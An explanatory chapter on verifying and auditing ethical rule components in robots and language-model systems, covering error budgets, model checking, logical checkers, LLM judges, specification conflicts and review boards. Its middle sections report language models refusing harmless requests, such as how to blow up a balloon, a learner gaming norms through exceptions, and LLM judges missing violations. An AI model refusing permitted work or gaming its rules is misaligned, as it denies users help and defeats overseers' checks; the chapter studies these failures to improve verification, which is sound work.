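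An accuracy of 95% may be excellent for one fact and unacceptable for another. To set a requirement, a team can work backwards from the harm:

```
highest acceptable error rate =
    harmful errors tolerated per year / chances to make the error per year
```

The table applies this to three errors, again with invented numbers.

| Error | Harm | Chances per year | Errors tolerated | Highest error rate | Tests needed, with no errors |
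|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive user read as refusing | Delayed or missing emergency call | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | About 600 |
| Refusing user read as unresponsive | Unwanted emergency call | 500 | 25 | 5% | About 60 |
| Free user read as busy at mealtime | Late reminder | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% | About 30 |

The last column uses a statistical rule of thumb. If n independent tests produce no errors, the true error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The tests have to resemble real use. Six hundred recordings of healthy actors lying on a laboratory floor would be weak evidence of the error rate for frail people in dark bedrooms.

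Users, carers and clinicians should help decide how many errors are tolerable, because that is an ethical judgement. Their decision also affects how engineers tune the software. If the software treats doubtful replies as no reply, it will miss fewer unconscious people but make more unwanted calls, which is the better trade-off based on this table.

A perception contract is a formal version of the same idea. It limits perception errors tightly enough for engineers to prove that the whole system is safe. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that existing contracts offer no guarantee if the robot moves to a place that looks different.

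Even in one place, an average can hide the errors that matter most. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, simulated a detector whose chance of spotting an obstacle depends on distance. Their formula gives 95% at 5 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 18% at 50 metres. The 95% chance at 5 metres doesn't help a car that needed to start braking much earlier. A requirement should therefore state the conditions in which the component needs the fact.

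### Simulation, hardware trials and fault injection

Simulation is the cheapest way to collect enough cases. Cleaveland and colleagues put a real object detector, YOLO11, into a driving simulator and recorded 181,000 results as a car approached an obstacle. They then ran 500 emergency stops to get a reliable crash rate to compare with their mathematical models' predictions. Each run started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and 330 ended in a crash.

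Hardware trials are slower than simulations but include delays and irregularities that a simulation may leave out. Simulation can help a team choose which trials to run, for example by finding situations where a small change in timing reverses the outcome. Calinescu and colleagues suggest using a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the particular robot and its surroundings, but say researchers still have to work out how to link such simulations formally to the written rules.

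In fault injection, testers deliberately give the component false or late facts, or withhold facts it needs. Unlike mutation testing, this leaves the rules unchanged. For ALMI, testers could report a refusal from an unresponsive user, delay the fall alert by three minutes, lose the user's reply, or keep sending an old reading after the sensor has failed. They should write down the acceptable responses before they start. Some of these faults will cause harm whatever the component does, so the team will need a second sensor or a different procedure.

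Peper and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to get within two units of a target. It succeeded in every run when its estimates of the target's position had ordinary random errors. A mathematical model built from the original data guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. But when the researchers shifted the estimates consistently to one side, the robot succeeded in about half its runs with a shift of 2.45 units and in only 2.5% with a shift of 3 units.

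Their method checks for this problem by collecting data in the new setting and calculating how likely it is that the old model still applies. The median score was between 0.65 and 0.78 in the original setting and zero in all ten shifted ones. The test was fairly easy, because they left out smaller shifts that they could not classify clearly.

### Probabilistic model checking

Ordinary model checking can show whether a failure is possible. With imperfect sensors the answer is nearly always yes, so a team also needs to know how likely the failure is. Probabilistic model checking calculates this from a model in which events have probabilities. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe its use on airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft, with tools such as PRISM and Storm. A requirement for ALMI might be:

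```
P≥0.99 ( ◇≤4 call )
```

This means that, after an unresponsive user falls, the probability of a call within four minutes must be at least 0.99. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that the robot detects 98% of falls and correctly recognises 95% of unresponsive users. If a misreading always prevents a timely call, the probability is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, and the robot does not meet the requirement. Perfect recognition would raise it only to 0.98, so the team has to improve the fall detector as well.

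Asking the user twice reduces the 5% error to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% only if the two errors are independent. They might not be, because software that misinterprets a groan once may well misinterpret it again. A model checker will do the arithmetic correctly under either assumption, so the team has to test whether the errors are independent.

The probabilities are estimates, so recent work replaces each one with a range, and the checker finds the worst result possible within those ranges. Cleaveland and colleagues tested several ways of doing this against the results of their 500 emergency stops. Predictions from models that used single estimates never included the true level of safety, whatever distance bands the researchers used. The full method allowed for both limited data and changes in accuracy within each band, and its predictions always included the true level.

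This caution can make the results very pessimistic. When Peper and colleagues divided the space in their model into squares one unit wide, the guaranteed success rate was only 3.6%. With squares 0.75 units wide, it was 69.5% for the same robot. A low guarantee may therefore mean that the model is too coarse, so the team should refine it before rejecting the design.

Another 2025 paper, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, models perception and control as separate steps and uses different perception probabilities for each scenario. A care team could likewise measure fall detection separately for day and night.

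These recent studies cover braking and navigation, but ethical facts can be harder to measure. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) found that the ethical systems it surveyed either gathered evidence in very simple ways or received it ready-made. It also notes that simulation can predict a collision but is poorly suited to predicting a threat to someone's autonomy.

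### What to do when a fact is uncertain

The component first needs a way to represent uncertainty. humanAssents could be true, false or "unknown", so that the rules can treat a missing answer differently from a refusal. Dennis and Fisher propose separate modules that gather evidence for the ethical component and can report how certain the evidence is and how serious the consequences might be.

If there is time, the component should look for more information. In Dennis and Fisher's example, a home-support robot finds its user smoking. It checks whether the user knows the dangers and, if so, does not interfere again. After a user falls, a robot could repeat its question more loudly or use a second sensor, within a firm time limit.

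When the time runs out, the decision should depend on which mistake would be worse. Suppose the people affected agree that leaving an unresponsive user without help is ten times as bad as making an unwanted call. If p is the probability that the user is unresponsive, the robot should call when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9%). A robot that is 85% sure of a refusal would therefore still call. Some users would object, so they need to see the threshold before release. Testers also need to check that when the software reports 85% confidence, it is right about 85% of the time.

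Asking a human is often sensible, but the answer is another input with its own error rate. The person needs a clear view of the scene and the option to reply "I can't tell". The team should also consider the harm that waiting for a second opinion could cause. A car that has already stopped behind a school bus can usually wait until the bus moves off, while a robot beside an unconscious person should call for help without waiting.

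## Rule components attached to language models and other learned systems

Language models now supply many of the input facts that rule components use. Developers also use rule components to constrain language models and other learned systems. They combine rules with learning in three main ways, not all of which leave a component that engineers can verify.

| Arrangement | When the rules apply | What engineers can verify |
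|---|---|---|
| A logical checker examines a language model's answers, or its calls to outside tools | Whenever the system runs | The checker and its rules, but not the step that turns language into facts |
| A rule-based supervisor restricts a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error | While the system runs, or only during training | The supervisor, though if it works only during training, this proves nothing about what the learner does later |
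| Developers train a model to follow written principles | Only during training | No part of the running system, so they can only examine the text and test the model's behaviour |

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models belong in the last row. A model trained on such a document has no separate part that applies the principles, so it has no ethical component to verify.

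### One request, step by step

An, Bayless and colleagues explain how Amazon's logical checker, Automated Reasoning checks, works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, first released in 2025. Their example is a park's admission policy, but a moral rule would go through the same steps. The policy is:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
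- People over 65 get 40% off, then pay a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the resulting fee with credits worth $1 each. Credits cost $0.60 each, in blocks of five, and using them cuts the discount to 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and a chatbot replies that this is not enough. The checker then takes three steps:

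1. Before any questions arrive, a language model translates the policy into formal rules. One of them is `(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`, which means that if it is the low season, the fee is 0.75 times the base fee.
2. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into a premise (a senior, low season, $35.40) and a conclusion (no entry). If the translations differ, the checker reports an ambiguity and gives no verdict.
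3. A solver searches for a case in which the rules and the premise are true but the conclusion is false.

The solver finds one. Without credits, the visit costs (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75, which is too much. With 15 credits, the fee is 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. The credits cover $15 of this and cost $9, so the visitor spends $32.125 before tax and $35.34 after it, and can get in with six cents to spare. The checker does not approve the chatbot's answer and shows both cases so that someone can correct it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, two language models current in 2025, had accepted the answer.

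### A correct solver with a bad translation

The solver reasons only about the formulas it receives. An and colleagues also translated an airline's refund policy, which begins by stating that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Exceptions come later in the document. The language model failed to connect the two passages and produced these rules, given here in plain words:

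```
flight operated and passenger did not travel → no refund
passenger was denied boarding                → refund
```

A chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been denied boarding that they could have a refund. Under these rules, that passenger both gets a refund and does not, so the solver classified the situation as impossible and the checker rejected the correct answer. Every logical step was valid, but the first rule needed an "unless" clause.

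A translation can also reverse a rule. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a telecoms policy that requires staff to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request. A language model translated this into a rule that banned payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills for which staff should send them. Yu and colleagues replayed the rule over recorded conversations that had ended successfully and found that it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests.

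They also counted the extracted rules that could not work as written. Of the 79 rules the language model proposed from an airline's policy, 29 (37%) had structural faults, as did 7 (13%) of the 53 it proposed from a retailer's. One rule required customers to prove their identity before the system did anything, including the look-ups that establish identity, so no conversation could have proceeded. A larger model made some of the same kinds of mistake. The percentages exclude errors of meaning, such as the reversed payment rule, so the full rate of mistranslation could be higher.

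No program can fully check a translation, because only the person who wrote the policy knows what they meant. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) makes this point and defines two ways to fail: a formula may allow something the writer did not intend, or rule out something they did. Several partial checks exist:

- Translate the rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then compare the two formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses any difference to find the step that changed the meaning. A match proves less, because the reversed payment rule could survive the whole trip unchanged.
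- Work out a sentence's possible readings by fixed linguistic rules, and certify a formula only if it matches one of them. *FOL-Proof* (2026) does this and abstains when the result is inconclusive. The certified reading may still not be the intended one.
- Run an analyser that finds syntax errors and rules with no effect, then have a second language model compare the result with the original text, as in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026).
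- Replay the rules over past conversations, as Yu and colleagues did.

People also need to read the rules. After several person-hours of corrections to the airline policy, Amazon's checker approved none of 18 wrong answers, down from 2, and 20 of 44 correct ones, up from 11. With only 18 wrong answers tested, the false approval rate could still be as high as about 17% by the 3/n rule of thumb.

Consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks contracts against company policies, and 97% of its decisions were identical across ten runs. That does not show the decisions were correct, because a mistranslated rule can produce the same wrong answer on every run.

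### False approvals and false refusals

An and colleagues report that their checker is 99.4% sound without any human corrections to the rules, meaning that it wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions. A checker that rejected everything would score 100% on this measure, so they also report how many correct answers theirs approved. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Checker | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
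|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's, three translations that must agree | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) | 5.6% |
| Amazon's, one translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 30 (5.4%) | 366 (32.4%) | 7.6% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 49 (8.8%) | 622 (55.0%) | 7.3% |

The single judge made about five times as many false approvals as Amazon's strictest setting, mostly because it approved nearly four times as many answers. At the judge's error rate per approval, the strictest setting's 179 approvals would have included about 13 false approvals instead of 10.

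That can be a sensible tradeoff for a refund chatbot, because the model can revise a rejected answer or pass the customer to a person. Three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% on policies from six businesses, although the checker itself graded the answers. The same tradeoff would be bad for a robot deciding whether to call an ambulance, because withholding approval can itself cause harm.

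Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, let the facts be uncertain. A language model drafts a reply, and the same model estimates the probability of facts such as "the request is harmful". A logic program combines the probabilities under written rules and recommends refusing, answering more helpfully or leaving the reply alone. They tested this on 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests:

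| Method | Harmful requests answered (of 200) | Harmless requests refused or needlessly limited (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 44 (22.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Policy text in the prompt | 0 (0.0%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Language-model judge | 12 (6.0%) | 13 (5.2%) |
| PL-Guard | 1 (0.5%) | 36 (14.4%) |

In one harmless case, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the model refused. The system estimated the probability of a refusal at 0.867 and of a harmless context at 0.621. Their product, about 0.54, is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system recommended answering.

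In another case, a user wanted someone else's official record. The system assigned a probability of 0.060 to the request being harmful and 0.107 to the reply being harmful. Their product is about 0.006, so the system allowed the reply. The solver calculated correctly, but the facts it used did not reflect the privacy risk. Chatterji and colleagues add that the benchmark's verdict is debatable, because the reply sent the user to the appropriate government office.

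PL-Guard would be hard to verify as a safeguard even with perfect facts, because the language model writes the final reply and may ignore PL-Guard's recommendation. Yu and colleagues' gate can block a tool call, and the way it handles missing facts is also worth copying. If nobody knows whether a condition holds, a rule that bans an action under that condition lets the action through, while a rule that requires the condition blocks it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer rules that require a condition for anything that needs a user's confirmation. *LEANGUARD* (2026) goes further and proves that its procedure for admitting tool calls is correct, but only relative to the formal policy and trusted inputs.

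### When a second language model judges compliance

Chatterji and colleagues used another language model to score their results, and many teams do the same because human reviewers are slow and expensive. A team has to measure the scoring model's error rate before relying on its scores.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, July 2026) simulated groups of AI agents competing in social media marketing, chatbot services and fishing. The agents had to follow norms adapted from real policies, and GPT-5 mini judged whether they did. Its verdicts matched those of a more expensive judge, GPT-5.4, for 81–89% of agents, but it flagged too few violations in all three environments.

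The scoring may have helped lower the violation rates, because the judge could give 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain or 1 for a clear violation, and only a score of 1 counted. Ye and Steinhardt reasonably describe their rates as conservative estimates. In a check before release, the same bias would be dangerous because it would make the system look more compliant than it was. Agreement of 81–89% between two language models also does not establish 81–89% accuracy, since both can make the same mistake.

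Judges can also disagree about what the rules mean. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three models whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

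One response was a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. o3 accepted it because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude faulted it for omitting well-established theories. Newer models may judge more accurately, but this disagreement is about what the document requires, which a more capable judge cannot settle alone.

A team that uses such a judge should have people label a random sample of the cases it passed as well as those it flagged. Reviewing only the flagged cases would reveal false alarms but not missed violations.

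### Contradictions and gaps in written specifications

Zhang and colleagues mainly looked for faults in the specification itself. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice, and tested 12 models from four companies on them. The models' responses diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

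They then tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own document, using a majority vote of the three judges. All five models failed to comply on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly. If five models answer very differently and none complies, the document may make compliance impossible. For example, it tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold risky information, and these principles conflict on some requests.

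The study also found gaps in the document. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges rated all the replies compliant because the document gave them no basis for preferring the more helpful ones.

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) object that models may disagree because of their training, and that a contradiction stays hidden if every model resolves it the same way. They therefore examined the text directly, keeping it in English because translating it into logic tends to lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must".

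They used a language model to help divide the August 2026 version of OpenAI's document into 405 rules and sort related rules of equal authority into 32 groups. They asked Claude Opus 5 to find pairs of rules that conflict. For each pair, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why no response could satisfy both rules, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict.

The method, which required the model to give evidence, produced 13 candidate contradictions, and two human reviewers accepted five. When the researchers removed the evidence requirement, the model reported 221 contradictions, of which three were genuine. Two simpler methods, which gave a model the whole document and asked for contradictions, produced 25 reports in total, none of them genuine.

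In one accepted case, a developer asks a model for only the translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", for use by another program. One rule requires the translation without comment, and another requires the model to point out false premises. Another accepted case is more doubtful. One rule allows a model to be politely reassuring, and another forbids flattery. The first rule does not require reassurance, so an honest reply without flattery obeys both, and the pair does not meet the researchers' own definition of an inconsistency.

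The search covered only pairs of rules, so it could not find conflicts that arise only among three or more. It also relied on a language model to decide whether two rules were incompatible, so it can find faults but cannot prove that a document has none. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began discussing the five cases internally.

### Supervising a system that learns by trial and error

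*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) puts a rule-based supervisor over a reinforcement learner. Software agents representing several stakeholders present arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. A symbolic program weighs these arguments, and the learner is trained to take the resulting judgement into account. A second program extracts such arguments from data, so people do not have to write them all by hand.

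The tests of the supervisor used simulated taxis, and Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees to future work. Engineers could verify how the supervisor weighs its arguments, but they would still have to test what the learner had learned from the supervisor's judgements.

Alcaraz also studies norm avoidance, in which a learner games its norms instead of following their purpose. It can do this by triggering an exception to a norm, which technically breaks no rule. The experiments vary whether the learner or something else triggered the exception, and whether a fully compliant route was available. Teams whose rules contain "unless" clauses could vary the same two conditions in their own tests.

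Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, suggest treating norms as hard limits and values as goals to pursue within them. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, use penalties for both. Their filter takes the action u₀ that a learned system proposes and replaces it with the action u that minimises:

```
(u − u₀)² + η × violation(u)
```

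The first term keeps the correction small, and η sets how much violations matter. Batzorig and colleagues show that the violation score is zero exactly when every norm is satisfied, that a best correction exists, and that the correction reduces deviation from the norms. The results are mathematical, with illustrative simulations, and they assume that someone can score each norm accurately as a number.

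Soft constraints do not guarantee compliance. Suppose a robot must not exceed 1 metre per second near people, the learner proposes 2, and the filter minimises the squared change in speed plus η times the excess speed. With η = 1, slowing to 1 metre per second gives (1 − 2)² + 0 = 1, while slowing to 1.5 gives 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The filter therefore selects 1.5, which breaks the limit. The robot stays within the limit only if η is at least 2, so a reviewer would need to check that value or insist on a hard limit.

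### Formal Raising

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose using explicit moral rules throughout a model's development instead of adding them at the end. They have built part of this, a small C program that describes each action with six yes-or-no statements, such as whether the action endangers life or involves a lie. The program compares two actions at the highest priority on which they differ.

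For example, if an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth would violate protection of life (priority 100) and lying would violate truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks the lie above the truth without needing a written exception. If two actions have the same violations, the program reports that it cannot choose between them.

This program would be easy to verify. Six statements give 2⁶ = 64 possible descriptions of an action and 64² = 4,096 pairs, so a computer could check every comparison almost instantly. Drechsler and Plump instead demonstrate the program with worked examples and stress that any guarantee depends on the chosen rules and on an accurate description of the world.

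Validation would be harder. The sample rules make non-discrimination a hard constraint, but not protection of life. If one action uses a discriminatory criterion but endangers nobody, and another treats everyone equally but endangers a life, the program chooses the second. It also records only whether an action endangers life, not how many lives. If one option endangers one person and involves a lie, and another endangers fifty people and involves no lie, the two tie on protection of life and the program chooses the second.

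Drechsler and Plump want to turn the program's verdicts into training examples and feedback for a learned model. A proof about the C program would not carry over to that model, which might learn the verdicts imperfectly or apply them wrongly in new situations. The guarantee would hold only if the program also checked the model's actions while the model ran. Drechsler and Plump accept that verifying the internals of arbitrary language models is unrealistic with current techniques, and recommend specifying the parts around the models, such as tool calls and memory operations.

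## Audits and review boards before release

The evidence about a component may be scattered across rule files, model-checker logs, test results and minutes of meetings with users. Before release, someone outside the development team has to collect it and decide whether it is good enough. An auditor checks that the evidence is complete and correct. A review board then examines it and either advises on the release or makes the decision.

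Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, point out that a machine's motivation to behave ethically comes from its designers, users and regulators. All of them need reassurance in a form they can use. A regulator may want to rerun a proof, while a user's daughter wants to know what happens if her mother refuses help.

### What the auditor should receive

The table shows what the file might contain for ALMI, the home-care robot.

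| Part of the file | Contents | How an auditor can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The homes, users and tasks the robot is for, and those it is not for | Look for users whom the description covers but nobody tested, such as deaf people |
| Sources of the rules | The law or principle behind each rule, and who agreed to it | Ask some of those people whether they still agree with the current wording |
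| Conflicts | Every conflict found, how the team resolved it, and any still open | Check whether a repair changed the ethics, as a shorter ban on calling does |
| Properties proved | Each property in words and in logic, its assumptions, and the version of the program checked | Rerun a proof, then add a deliberate fault and run it again |
| Test results | Expected answers, dated before the tests, and all the failures | Add cases the team has not seen |
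| Input error rates | A rate for each fact, with the number of tests and the conditions | Compare the conditions with the intended use |
| Known gaps | Situations the rules do not cover, and what the robot does in them | Check that users and carers know about them |

An empty list of known gaps is a bad sign. ALMI's list should include the case of a user who refuses help and then loses consciousness, which R3′ does not cover.

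An auditor can find many faults just by comparing documents. Examples include the two different lengths given for ALMI's ban on calling and the reversed ranking in the program for the aircraft with failed brakes. Finding either mismatch takes patience and access to both documents, but no training in logic or ethics.

### One claim from top to bottom

An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

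Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. For ALMI, one main claim might be: "If a user falls and does not respond to the robot's question, the robot gets a call through to emergency support within four minutes at least 99% of the time." This depends on four smaller claims:

1. The rules require the call. The evidence is rule R3′ and a search of the whole rule set for anything that could block it.
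2. The program follows the rules. The evidence is a model check of the design, plus tests that the code on the robot matches the model.
3. The robot detects the fall and recognises that the user has not responded. The evidence is a set of trials.
4. The call gets through. The evidence is test calls from real homes, including some with a poor connection.

The fourth claim is easy to forget because a model checker treats CallEmergencySupport as a completed call. In a real home, the robot can issue the command and fail to reach anyone.

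Even if the first two claims are certain, the robot can still miss the fall, mistake a groan for an answer, or fail to connect. If these three failures are independent and equally likely, each step has to work about 99.7% of the time, since 0.997³ ≈ 0.991. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the team would need to run about 1,000 tests of each step without a failure to show this.

The third claim is the most likely to be false, and the weakest part of the argument for it is the move from the trials to people's homes. The case needs an argument for why results from staged falls should hold there. Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in a published template for AI safety cases, where evidence was attached directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why it supported that claim.

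The wording of the main claim matters too. The claim does not cover someone who refuses help and then loses consciousness, because that person has responded to the robot's question. If the team had written "if a user is unconscious", the claim would be false, and the 1,000 tests might never reveal it.

Feakins and colleagues also object to writing the case at the end. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and crash-free tests are only part of the evidence. A team that starts its case a week before launch will be tempted to collect only evidence that supports a decision it has already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". An auditor can check for this by asking which design decisions the case changed. ALMI's developers could point to userResponsive, the measure they added after finding that R3 failed people who could not answer.

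### An assurance case for ethics

The claim about emergency calls doesn't cover the larger question of whether anyone should have this robot at home. In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) put that question at the top of the tree. Their main claim is that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended setting, is ethically acceptable. They count it as acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. "Reasonably" excludes objections from people who only want an advantage for themselves.

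To support the claim, a team lists everyone affected and fills in three tables, covering the benefits to each group, the remaining risks to each group, and the constraints on people's autonomy. It then looks at the tables together:

- No group should bear only risks, and a group that bears risks for very little benefit should receive compensation.
- The system should not unduly constrain anyone's autonomy or entrench existing inequalities.
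- Specialists and the people affected, or their representatives, propose changes until they can all accept the result.

Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robotaxi service. Human taxi drivers might lose their jobs and gain nothing, so the operator would have to offer something like retraining or redeployment. They conclude that the service should not go ahead if no change can remove a problem of this kind.

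They admit that nobody has settled how to measure many of the entries, including psychological harm and constraints on autonomy. A harder problem is that people may disagree about what is reasonable. One ALMI user might insist that a refusal of help should be final, while another user's daughter wants the robot to call for help every time. Both could be sincere, with neither seeking an unfair advantage. The tables would make their disagreement easier to see, but somebody would still have to resolve it.

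The first real trial of the method was on Dora, an automated assistant that phones NHS patients, for example after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Dora relies on learned language processing and has no separate ethical component, but the argument works the same way. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) worked through the argument for Dora in four workshops.

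Dora had already done well in conventional tests. In one study it flagged about 94% of the patients whom an ophthalmologist would have flagged, a measure called sensitivity. The workshops found that the developer had considered the risks to patients much more thoroughly than the risks to frontline clinicians, which those tests could not have shown. Clinicians had little say in whether to use Dora and little ability to intervene once the calls began, yet they might be blamed if something went wrong. Dora might also leave them with only the difficult cases, which could speed up burnout. Letting clinicians step into calls would give them more control but lose some of the benefit of phoning 80 patients at once.

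This is decent evidence that the method can reveal a neglected group, but weaker evidence that the method changes products. Twelve NHS trusts were already using Dora, three of the paper's six authors worked for its developer, and Kaas and colleagues reported questions to investigate rather than changes to the system. They described the results as interim and planned more workshops with a wider range of people.

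### What a board can judge

A proof takes the rules as given, so it cannot show that the right people helped write them. ALMI's developers consulted potential users and carers, but a review board might ask who represents the emergency operators who will answer unwanted calls, or the visitors whom the robot's camera records.

The board also has to judge trade-offs that different rule sets, each consistent, would settle differently. A model checker can verify a rule that bans calling for one minute or for four, but it cannot show which is fairer to the user. A proof also cannot show that a robot is better than a pendant alarm, which costs less and has no camera. Kaas and colleagues note that emerging regulation does not generally require developers to show that a system will bring any benefit in practice. A board can still ask for that evidence.

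### Membership, independence and access

Porter and colleagues recommend that a review board include several disciplines, adequate representation of the most vulnerable people at risk, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop powerful interests from dominating. Representation is hard to achieve when a robot's users have cognitive impairments. Carers can speak for them, but a carer who worries about falls may want the robot to override refusals that the user would want it to respect. Including both carers and users would be sensible, with more than one user so that none has to contradict a room of specialists alone.

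A review board's independence depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss its members. Employees know the system better than outsiders do, but they have more to lose by delaying a launch. A reasonable compromise is a board with an outside chair, a majority of outside members, fixed terms, and staff engineers who answer questions but do not vote.

The board needs the whole audit file, including failed tests, and the right to ask for more. A summary can be accurate but omit the key number, as the figure for Stanford's first 10,000 vaccine doses did. Members may have to sign confidentiality agreements to see this material, but those agreements should let them publish their conclusion and any disagreement with the developer.

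### Should the board be able to stop a release?

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an advisory ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned in a public statement, and the company paused the project.

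The case shows that advice can work when a company is willing to take it. When Axon was not, the members' only remaining power was to resign, which they could do only once. This is the main argument for giving boards binding authority. Just before launch, when a board's judgment matters most, the company is under pressure to treat every remaining problem as tolerable and can easily overrule a board that only advises.

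There are good arguments against giving a review board a veto over release. Delay can harm people by keeping a useful system from them. In one cataract service that used Dora, for example, the average wait for a follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three or four. Engineers may also leave the board to take the blame for failures and stop looking for problems they expect it to catch. A veto also gives the developer a reason to appoint friendly members or to describe a product in a way that avoids review.

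Researchers in programmes that participate in Stanford's Ethics and Society Review cannot receive their grants until they have described their project's risks to society and worked through them with a faculty panel. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and society review*, surveyed and interviewed researchers who had dealt with the panel in its first year. All of them were willing to submit future projects, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%, and researchers may overstate the influence of a panel that controls their funding. The panel also reviews projects before the work starts, when changes are easy, so a board that first sees a finished robot will probably have less influence on its design.

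Hospitals have begun to review algorithms before using them. In *Standing on FURM Ground* (2024), Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues describe assessments of six AI systems at Stanford Health Care. Each assessment combined an ethical review with estimates of usefulness, cost and technical feasibility. Two of the six moved on to planning and implementation. That suggests the process was more than a formality, but cost or feasibility, rather than ethical objections, may have stopped the other four.

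None of this evidence compares similar projects with and without a binding board. For a component that can cause serious physical harm, it is probably best to have two ways to block a release. If the component fails to meet a technical limit agreed in advance, such as an error rate for missed falls, the release should stop without a vote, as Calinescu and colleagues recommend. On questions of value, the board's objection should also stop the release unless a named executive overrules it in writing and publishes the reasons. This keeps the company responsible and makes the board harder to ignore.

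### What the standards ask for

Three standards are useful for preparing the audit file, though none of them certifies that a set of moral rules is correct.

IEEE 7000, an engineering standard published in 2021, sets out a process for designing systems around ethical values. The design team studies where people will use the system, asks stakeholders which values are at stake, ranks those values, and turns them into requirements that it can trace through the design. The standard does not prescribe the ranking, so two teams could follow it properly and rank safety and autonomy in opposite orders.

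**IEEE 7001**, also from 2021, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, bystanders, certifiers and accident investigators, so a team can set a target for each group and test whether it has met it. One of the levels for users calls for a function that explains the system's latest action on request. For example, ALMI might explain that it called for help because the user did not answer. That explanation could be clear but wrong if the user had answered and the robot had not detected the reply.

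BS 8611:2023 is British guidance on the ethical design and use of robots. Designers who follow it identify ethical hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy and misplaced trust, and then assess and reduce the risks. For ALMI, one hazard is that users stop wearing their pendant alarms because they assume the robot will notice every fall. Because BS 8611 is only guidance, a supplier who claims to "comply" with it has not passed any test.

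### Pre-market assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess them before putting them on the market, but as of December 2026 this duty does not yet apply because the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start.

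| Type of high-risk system | Duties now start |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software for sorting emergency calls | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

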